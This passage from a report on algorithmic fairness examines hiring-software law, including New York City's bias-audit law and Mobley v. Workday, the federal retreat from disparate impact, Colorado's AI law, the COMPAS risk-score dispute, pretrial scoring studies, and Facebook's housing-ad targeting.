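The ban rules out much of what fairness researchers would try first in hiring software today. A designer cannot set separate cut-offs for men and women, add bonus points for a group, or reorder a shortlist at the end until each race has its share. A vendor might argue that a program for ranking CVs is not a "test" in the sense of the Act, but relying on that would be risky.

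Designers have more freedom to change a test before anyone takes it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The court reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test because of race, it may not discard the results for that reason either, unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But it added that employers may consider race when designing a test, to give everyone a fair opportunity. If a vendor finds that a question about career breaks lowers women's scores without improving accuracy, it can delete the question for everybody.

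Engineers can use data on sex while training a machine learning model, penalising it for gaps between men and women, and then score every applicant with the same formula. The wording of section 106 does not settle whether this is lawful. Identical CVs get identical scores, which looks lawful, but the engineers chose the weights to change how many women pass, and a court could see that as altering the results because of sex.

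### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires employers that use hiring software to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

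For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor reports the share of each race and sex that the tool accepts. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The law does not cover age or disability. An employer may keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply.

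These ratios can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Equal shares of men and women might score above the median while men take nearly all of the top 5%, and the audit would show no disparity even if the employer interviewed only that top 5%. The ratios also don't measure whether the tool can pick good workers. Narayanan pointed out that a coin toss would satisfy statistical parity, and Gerchick and colleagues found a nearly literal example, in which some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. The law allows such "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own. It also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the same vendor seemed to share some results.

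Few employers published audit reports. *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) found only five companies with public results in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job-seekers would, and found audit reports for 18 and notices to applicants for 13. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of it may fall outside the law.

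The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. When the students found nothing on an employer's website, they could not tell whether the employer was breaking the law, had no such tool, or had decided that its tool was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Because of it, nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

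In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of audits left some people out for that reason. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and a further *x* applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

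s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x)

Applicants whose group is unknown can change an impact ratio substantially. Say a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool selected all 20, the women's rate would be 65/120 and the ratio 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues found that, across the audits that reported the missing numbers, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and were rejected. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

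The city's enforcement was no more thorough than the audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

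The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it got so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, though their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's. The agency now has a more aggressive commissioner and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools, but most of its warnings are about pricing and subscriptions.

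### Edelman's theory and the missing audits

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying how employers' own practices come to define what the law requires of them. In *Working Law* (2016), she described this process in stages. Congress bans discrimination without saying what counts as compliance. Employers, advised by lawyers and personnel managers, respond with visible measures such as written policies, diversity offices and grievance procedures. These spread until everyone in the field takes them for compliance, whether or not they change who gets hired. Finally, judges start to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. In a study of federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and her colleagues found that judges increasingly did so without asking whether the measures worked.

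In this report's terms, firms have helped to write a fairness standard that is meant to restrain them. Local Law 144 is a good test because researchers have studied it from the start.

The early stages fit well. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. Employers then decided for themselves whether they were covered, with guidance from law firms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* says that employers "can properly note that they are not covered" as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. An employer might meet that condition by having a manager glance at each shortlist before approving it.

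The theory explains what came next less well. The employers Edelman studied advertised their compliance, sometimes instead of changing anything, but about 95% of the employers in the student survey had no audit to show. Wright and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for at least some of them. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win a much larger discrimination case. An employer that reasons this way is weighing two legal risks and has no interest in looking compliant.

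Those that did publish behaved more as Edelman would predict. One audit based entirely on test data came with a traffic-light dashboard on which every result was green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. The city agency's review found one problem in 32 audits, which suggests that the agency, too, was checking whether a document existed more than how good it was.

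Deference by judges, the final stage, has had little chance to happen because job-seekers can't sue under the audit law. The Comptroller's review also shows that another public body can interrupt the process. The evidence supports Edelman on who decides what the law covers, but it doesn't show that audits have become the accepted proof of fair hiring. A new count of posted audits would help to separate the two explanations. Federal agencies have since stopped pursuing disparate impact, which lowers the risk of publishing a bad ratio. If fear of liability kept employers from posting audits, more of them should be doing so now, though the effect might be small because applicants can still sue for disparate impact.

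### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening algorithm discriminated on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*.

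The case matters partly because the defendant, Workday, supplies screening software to employers. New York's law binds employers but not their suppliers, although the suppliers build the tools and hold most of the data. Workday argued that the discrimination statutes did not cover it because it was not an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that had handed their screening over to it. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40 whom employers had rejected through Workday's system.

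In June 2026 the dispute turned to state law. Workday, which is based in California, argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* (Law360) reports that the judge called this position "odd" and said it might instead expose the company to the laws of all 50 states. The same month she refused to dismiss the disputed claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), which include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

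None of these rulings is a finding that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. To prove discrimination, the plaintiffs will need selection rates by group, and they will have to account for differences in how each employer sets up the software. If they get those rates into evidence, the public could learn more about Workday's tools than the audits have revealed about all vendors' tools.

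### The federal withdrawal

Mobley's case rests on statutes, so it can continue while the federal government abandons disparate impact, the doctrine behind it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on the doctrine when they enforce anti-discrimination laws. The EEOC and the Justice and Energy Departments rescinded guidance on it the same year, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a final rule removing it from the department's regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

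Federal agencies withdrew further from disparate-impact enforcement in 2026. On 10 June the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding its provisions on disparate impact and would take no action on it (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department issued a final rule on 23 July that took effect at once, without the usual public comment period. In early August the Federal Trade Commission adopted an enforcement policy of not bringing disparate-impact cases, which it said exceeded its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The Health Department's rule eliminating disparate impact is also final (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should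 treat arrest and conviction records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

Two further steps that matter more for hiring software were still proposals when reported. The EEOC has sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. This appears to be the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths guideline. The commission also voted on 21 July to scrap the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers count their staff by race and sex, and took public comments until 24 August, according to Morrissette's (2026) *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. Ending the form could cause trouble in New York, where Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare the groups listed on the EEO-1. The city would probably have to write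 its own list.

The Transportation, Education and Health rules apply mainly to bodies that receive federal funds, such as transit agencies, schools and hospitals. The change for private employers is that the EEOC is no longer likely to bring a case. The 1991 statute is still in force, and only Congress can repeal it.

### Does the doctrine push employers to decide by race?

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind judges, declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It said that they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making", according to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). The reasoning is that an employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 faces an expensive study to prove that its test predicts performance, and perhaps a lawsuit. Hiring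 a few more people from the group with the lower rate would be cheaper, so the guidelines push employers to choose by race, which is illegal disparate treatment.

The General Aptitude Test Battery is good evidence for this argument. The test had a large adverse impact, and the employment service responded as the argument predicts, as did New Haven years later when it discarded its exam. Wright and colleagues, who favour stronger regulation, also say that employers and developers have a strong incentive to aim for an impact ratio of 0.8. But Congress responded to the problem in 1991 by banning adjusted scores while keeping disparate impact, and New Haven lost its case. Employers can also reach 0.8 without considering any applicant's race, by dropping requirements that the job does not need. How often they do this rather than adjust scores is an empirical question, and secret adjustments would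 be hard to detect.

Because disparate impact is in the statute, the office proposed to narrow it rather than abolish it. It wants courts to read the statute as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers could defend a practice as merely rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and point to an alternative that served the employer equally well.

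In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied with their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which argues that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress has passed, and that state laws against unjustified disparate impact remain in force whatever the federal government does. The guidance stresses that the impact must be unjustified, so a gap alone is not illegal, and an employer with a real need for a test may keep it unless a less harmful option is available. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, adds that the law protects people of every race and sex. In 2021 the agency used the law to win relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire because of a test. Many of them had already driven trucks successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job.

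The two sides therefore disagree less about the principle than they seem to, and more about who has to prove what. In *Griggs*, for example, Duke Power said it had introduced its requirements to improve the general quality of its workforce, which sounds rational and helpful to a business. Under the Justice Department's reading, the company might well have won, unless the judges had inferred bad intent from when it introduced the tests. Under the same reading, a vendor of hiring software would no longer need a study showing that its scores predict performance. Burrows points out that the duty to have such a study is among the few legal incentives for making these products work at all.

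### Colorado's replacement law

Some states went beyond defending the old doctrine, and Colorado's legislation went furthest. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). The original law was "never implemented" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so no employer had to comply with it.

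The new law is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Banks, for example, will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions about customers, show people the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the change as a shift of attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. But the duties Crosman lists are procedural. A bank could fulfil all of them and still refuse one group twice as often as another, and anyone who objected would have to rely on older discrimination laws.

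Businesses are still contesting the details. The state attorney general has said that enforcement will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Mills reported in October that enforcement was on hold because of the xAI suit, so the replacement could take effect in January before anyone is enforcing it.

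## Criminal risk scores in the United States: the COMPAS dispute and the turn against pretrial scoring

American criminal courts have no numerical threshold for when the risk scores they consult before jailing someone become suspect, unlike employers, who can look up the selection ratio at which a hiring test does. Since 2016, journalists, a software company, judges and civil rights groups have argued for different fairness standards for these scores. The argument began with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, since renamed equivant.

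### What a COMPAS score is

Staff complete a 137-item questionnaire using the person's criminal record and an interview. No item is about race, but one is about how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. The software then scores the person from 1 to 10 on several risks, including reoffending and violent reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

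Northpointe treats the COMPAS formula as a trade secret. Its documentation describes a weighted sum, according to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018). The inputs to the violence score are current age, age at first arrest, and subscales for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items do not enter the risk scores because they measure needs.

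Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections officials plan supervision and treatment, and courts later adopted it. In Broward County, Florida, judges mainly use it to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In Wisconsin, the COMPAS assessment is attached to the report that a judge reads before sentencing.

### The Broward County figures

On 23 May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They kept only the 11,757 who were awaiting trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to court and jail records up to April 2016. When they checked 400 cases by hand, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

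ProPublica counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them and booked them into jail for a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

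Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a judge looking at a score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and a given score meant about the same likelihood for both races. Even by ProPublica's count, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants labelled higher risk went on to reoffend. Northpointe's standard was predictive parity, while ProPublica's was equal error rates. Chouldechova's identity explains how both sides' figures could be right.

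The identity also helps explain the gap. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black reoffenders but only 52% of the white ones. The false positive rate for Black defendants is therefore 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%. If COMPAS had flagged only 52% of Black reoffenders, and its flags had been right just as often, the rate would have been about 33%. So the higher base rate accounts for part of the gap. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged Black defendants more readily whether or not they would reoffend, as a single cut-off does whenever one group's scores run higher.

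Moving the cut-off does not reduce the racial disparity much. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly given that rating.

### Objections to the data and the method

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) accused ProPublica of faulty statistics and said it had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS. They preferred a test similar to Northpointe's. The data contained a mistake that neither they nor Northpointe noticed, and it was found three years later.

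ProPublica's records ended in April 2016, so defendants scored after 1 April 2014 could not have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica removed only those who had not reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the file. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. Barenstein discovered the error by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019).

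| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Higher-risk labels that were right | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction does not change ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the mistake involved only people who did. It is more of a problem for Northpointe, because with the corrected data a higher-risk label is right about half the time, and the difference between the races on Northpointe's own measure grows from four percentage points to six.

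ProPublica had also run a regression, which found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and record who were equally likely to reoffend. This result is weaker. Rudin and colleagues partly reconstructed COMPAS and concluded that its scores fall steeply with age among young defendants and more gently among older ones. Once they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the scores no longer clearly depended on race. ProPublica's published regression used three age bands, not the straight-line age effect that Rudin and colleagues criticize, but the bands are also crude because they treat 26- and 44-year-olds the same. Rudin and colleagues lacked many of the questionnaire answers, so their reconstruction is a hypothesis.

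They also found that a score based only on age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. One could take this as a defence of COMPAS or as a reason to worry about using age. They concluded that the argument over fairness had distracted attention from COMPAS's secrecy. Simple published rules based on age and past offences predict reoffending about as well, and a defendant can check them for errors. They found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores, and could not tell whether the cause was the formula or a typing mistake.

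All of these analyses count arrests because undetected crimes go unrecorded. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, as can happen when patrols follow earlier arrest records, a score can predict arrests equally well for both races and still exaggerate how much crime Black defendants commit. Choosing a different fairness measure would not correct this, because it would be calculated from the same arrests.

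ProPublica's data remained in use after the dispute. Researchers with no particular interest in bail began testing new fairness methods on it, and it became perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that many such papers use the data to show that a method performs well without considering how criminal justice works. For three years, researchers were also using a file that wrongly included 998 people.

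### A warning label in Wisconsin

Seven weeks after ProPublica's story, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) whether judges could use COMPAS at all. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and gave him six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

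Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he could not test a secret formula, he was entitled to a sentence based on himself and not on a group, and COMPAS took his sex into account. The justices rejected all three arguments. They said he could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the report, even if he could not see how Northpointe weighted them. They accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals. For example, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score without ever having committed a violent offence. But they reasoned that a judge who weighs the score along with everything else is still sentencing an individual.

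They argued that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. Data from Broward County support this. The county did not use Northpointe's separate version for women, and 61% of men rated high risk there reoffended within two years, against 48% of women. The same rating therefore meant a different likelihood of reoffending for men and women, a fault that Northpointe said COMPAS did not have with respect to race.

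The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's findings, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and declined to say who was right. It ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community. Every report containing a COMPAS score must now carry written cautions, including that the formula is secret, that some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

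So Wisconsin adopted a procedural standard of fairness, which a score can meet whatever its error rates. The cautions are accurate but seem hard for a judge to use. A judge told that a score of 8 may be too high for a Black defendant still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4. The limits may also be easy to satisfy. Loomis's judge had mentioned the score while ruling out probation, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without it, and the justices accepted this.

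### Did campaigners improve COMPAS?

Dolata and colleagues cite improvements in COMPAS, which they attribute to pressure from non-governmental organisations, as an example of a system responding to its environment. The example would be useful if it were right, but their source, Washington's *How to Argue with an Algorithm* (2017), is about how lawyers should debate algorithmic predictions in court, which makes it an odd source for a claim about product development.

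The record does support the claim that pressure changed the paperwork around COMPAS. The cautions in Wisconsin are a direct result of Loomis's appeal and of the research that the justices cited, including ProPublica's. Northpointe defended the product. It contested ProPublica's choice of measure in 2016, and in 2018, as equivant, it contested a study in *Science Advances* which found that COMPAS was no more accurate than untrained people recruited online. COMPAS may well have changed since. But showing that it became fairer would require comparing the old and new versions' error rates by race, which Dolata and colleagues do not do. Because the formula is secret, an outsider would more or less have to repeat ProPublica's work on newer scores to make that comparison.

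### Reformers change their minds

Courts had adopted pretrial risk scores largely as a reform. Under cash bail, a judge sets an amount the defendant must put up to go home before trial, and people who cannot find the money stay in jail, including many who pose little danger. Many reformers in the early 2010s thought a score would be fairer than either cash bail or a judge's hunch. Green notes that courts adopted scores partly out of worry about biased judges. Most of these courts used tools other than COMPAS, commonly the Public Safety Assessment, a free tool from the Arnold foundation with nine inputs. Its weights were published, so the complaint about secrecy did not apply to it.

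In July 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community organisations, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, issued a joint statement opposing pretrial risk assessment. They argued that tools built on arrest data from unequal policing would repeat its results and make them look objective. For places that used the tools anyway, they set conditions: a tool should never recommend detention, defence lawyers should be able to challenge it, and nobody should be jailed before trial without a full individual hearing. The American Civil Liberties Union signed, although its New Jersey branch had campaigned for that state's bail reform, which relied on a risk assessment tool called the Public Safety Assessment.

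The Pretrial Justice Institute, a non-profit that had promoted the tools for years, also turned against them in February 2020, announcing that they could no longer be part of a fair pretrial system.

There was also a statistical argument against pretrial scores, because violent crime by people awaiting trial is rare. Stanford Rewired's *Encoded Bias* reports that fewer than 1% of people released before trial in Cook County, Illinois, were rearrested for a violent offence. Suppose the true figure is 1%, and a tool flags half of the people who will commit a violent offence and 10% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 people released, it flags 5 correctly and 99 wrongly, so about 95% of its flags are mistakes. A judge who detained everyone it flagged would jail about 20 people for each one who would have committed a violent offence. Defenders of scores can answer that judges without a tool face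 the same problem and probably do worse, but that is an argument for detaining very few people, with or without a tool.

A 2018 California law would have abolished cash bail and had local courts sort most defendants by risk. The state's branches of the American Civil Liberties Union backed the bill at first, then opposed it when late amendments gave judges wider power to detain. The bail bond industry, which the law would have put out of business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law, which was Proposition 25 on the ballot. The result can't be read as a public verdict on algorithms, because the "no" side included bail companies, people who wanted offenders locked up, and civil rights groups that wanted far fewer people in jail. The result also kept cash bail, which those civil rights groups opposed.

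### What Kentucky's judges did with the scores

The best evidence from the period is about judges, although the joint statement was mostly about the tools. A Kentucky law made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in June 2011. It required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason not to.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson 2018) uses records of more than a million criminal cases to compare outcomes before and after Kentucky's law took effect. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but 29% were. Bail-setting changed sharply when the law took effect, while the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Both effects faded over the next few years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and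 pretrial crime rose somewhat. Comparing the months on either side of a known date gives persuasive evidence about the sudden change, but less persuasive evidence about the slow fade, because other things in Kentucky were changing during that time too.

The larger gains for white defendants, described earlier, came from differences between regions. Once Stevenson accounted for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

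Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined a narrower outcome, the first bail decision. Before the law took effect, similar shares of Black and white defendants were offered release without money bail. Afterwards the share rose to a little over 25% for Black defendants and to more than 35% for white ones. Much of this gap again reflected differences between counties. But Albright also compared decisions by the same judge in the same period, which rules out geography as an explanation, and found that judges overrode the recommendation more often when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white.

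The two studies can both be right, because a defendant who has to pay bail may still manage to, so a gap in the first decision need not produce an equal gap in who stays in jail. Albright's result is a problem especially for Northpointe's side of the COMPAS argument. Predictive parity is supposed to ensure that a score means the same thing whatever the defendant's race. But judges in Kentucky seem to have treated Black defendants as more dangerous than others with the same "moderate" score, and no change to the formula would have stopped them.

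### The case for keeping scores

People who still defend the scores compare them with judges, who decide bail in a few minutes, with biases that nobody measures. A statistical rule is usually at least as accurate as unaided professional judgement. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated a release algorithm on several years of New York City cases. They estimated that it could have cut pretrial failures, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no more failures. It could have done this while also jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. These figures assume that the algorithm's decision is final, but judges in Kentucky often overrode their risk tool's recommendations.

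New Jersey is the best real-world example for defenders of pretrial scoring. In January 2017 it almost eliminated cash bail and gave judges the Public Safety Assessment. By the end of 2018 its pretrial jail population was 44% lower than three years earlier, according to the state's courts, but Black people still made up 54% of the jail population, the same share as in 2012. It is unclear how much the score contributed to the decline, because the state changed its detention rules at the same time and the jail population had started falling before the law took effect. Stanford Rewired reports increases elsewhere. Pretrial detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after it adopted a tool, and the pretrial jail population in Fresno, California, grew from 1,600 to about 2,000 in two years.

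Simple before-and-after counts like these cannot isolate a score's effect, but a randomised trial can. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment in about half of nearly 1,900 cases, chosen in effect at random, and withheld it in the rest. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) found that seeing the score did not make cash bail decisions noticeably more accurate, and that following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The trial covered one county and one tool, and it was too small to rule out modest benefits. Its design is still the strongest anyone has applied to the question, and its results give little support to either the hopes of 2011 or the fear that judges simply follow the score.

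The most informative study of outcomes under COMPAS is *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues. They compared more than 10,000 Broward County court records from before and after the county introduced the tool, looking at whether a sentence included confinement. People with low scores were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened.

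An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose judges used to confine half of all defendants, whatever their race. With risk scores, they confine 20% of defendants rated low and 60% of those rated high. If 60% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants are rated low, confinement falls to 36% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. Both groups are confined less often than before, but there is now a racial gap of eight percentage points.

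If the Broward estimates are right, dropping COMPAS to close the gap would be levelling down, because more people of both races would be locked up. Someone who cares most about reducing the number of Black defendants in jail should then want to keep it, while someone who cares most about equal treatment should not. But the study compares two periods, so it can't fully rule out other reasons why sentencing became more lenient. It may also be possible to confine fewer people without scoring anyone, as the joint statement's signatories would argue.

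### After the reversal

In September 2023, Illinois became the first state to end cash bail completely. Prosecutors who want to detain someone must ask for a hearing, and judges may consider a risk score but may not refuse release on that basis alone. These rules are closer to the conditions in the 2018 statement than to Kentucky's law. Many other courts have continued to use scores.

In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to list the places that had largely abolished cash bail, so that agencies could identify federal money to withhold from them. The order is about bail, not algorithms, but it makes abolishing cash bail, the reform that risk scores were meant to support, more expensive.

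The Justice Department's withdrawal of its disparate impact rules also matters for risk scores, because many state courts and sheriffs receive the department's grants. Private individuals had been unable to sue under those rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so only the government could enforce them. A Black defendant who thinks a risk score's error rates differ by race must now rely on state law or on a constitutional claim like the one Loomis lost.

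## Housing advertisements on Facebook: a fairness target set by legal settlement

Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted a numerical limit on racial gaps in who sees housing advertisements, while courts that use risk scores have no such limit on their racial gaps. In January 2023 Meta and the US Justice Department agreed on how closely the people who see a housing ad must resemble the people who could have seen it. The agreement is based on the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing discrimination on grounds including race, religion, sex, disability and family status. Facebook's critics at first blamed advertisers and the options Facebook gave them, but by 2022 the government also blamed the algorithm that chooses who sees each ad.

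### From the advertiser's menu to the algorithm

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups from their audience. Facebook promised to catch illegal ads, but a year later ProPublica could still exclude African Americans, Muslims, mothers of high school students and people interested in wheelchair ramps from housing ads. Its reporters later found job ads that companies had hidden from women and older workers.

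In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups. It created a separate portal for housing, employment and credit ads, with fewer ways to choose an audience. Since December 2019 housing advertisers have had no targeting options that Meta considers to describe or relate to a protected group, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Facebook also modified Lookalike Audience, a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. A landlord with mostly white tenants could have used it to find more people like them. The new version, Special Ad Audience, could still rely on characteristics that correlate with race or sex, much as insurers' prices still relied on characteristics that correlate with sex after insurers removed sex from the formula.

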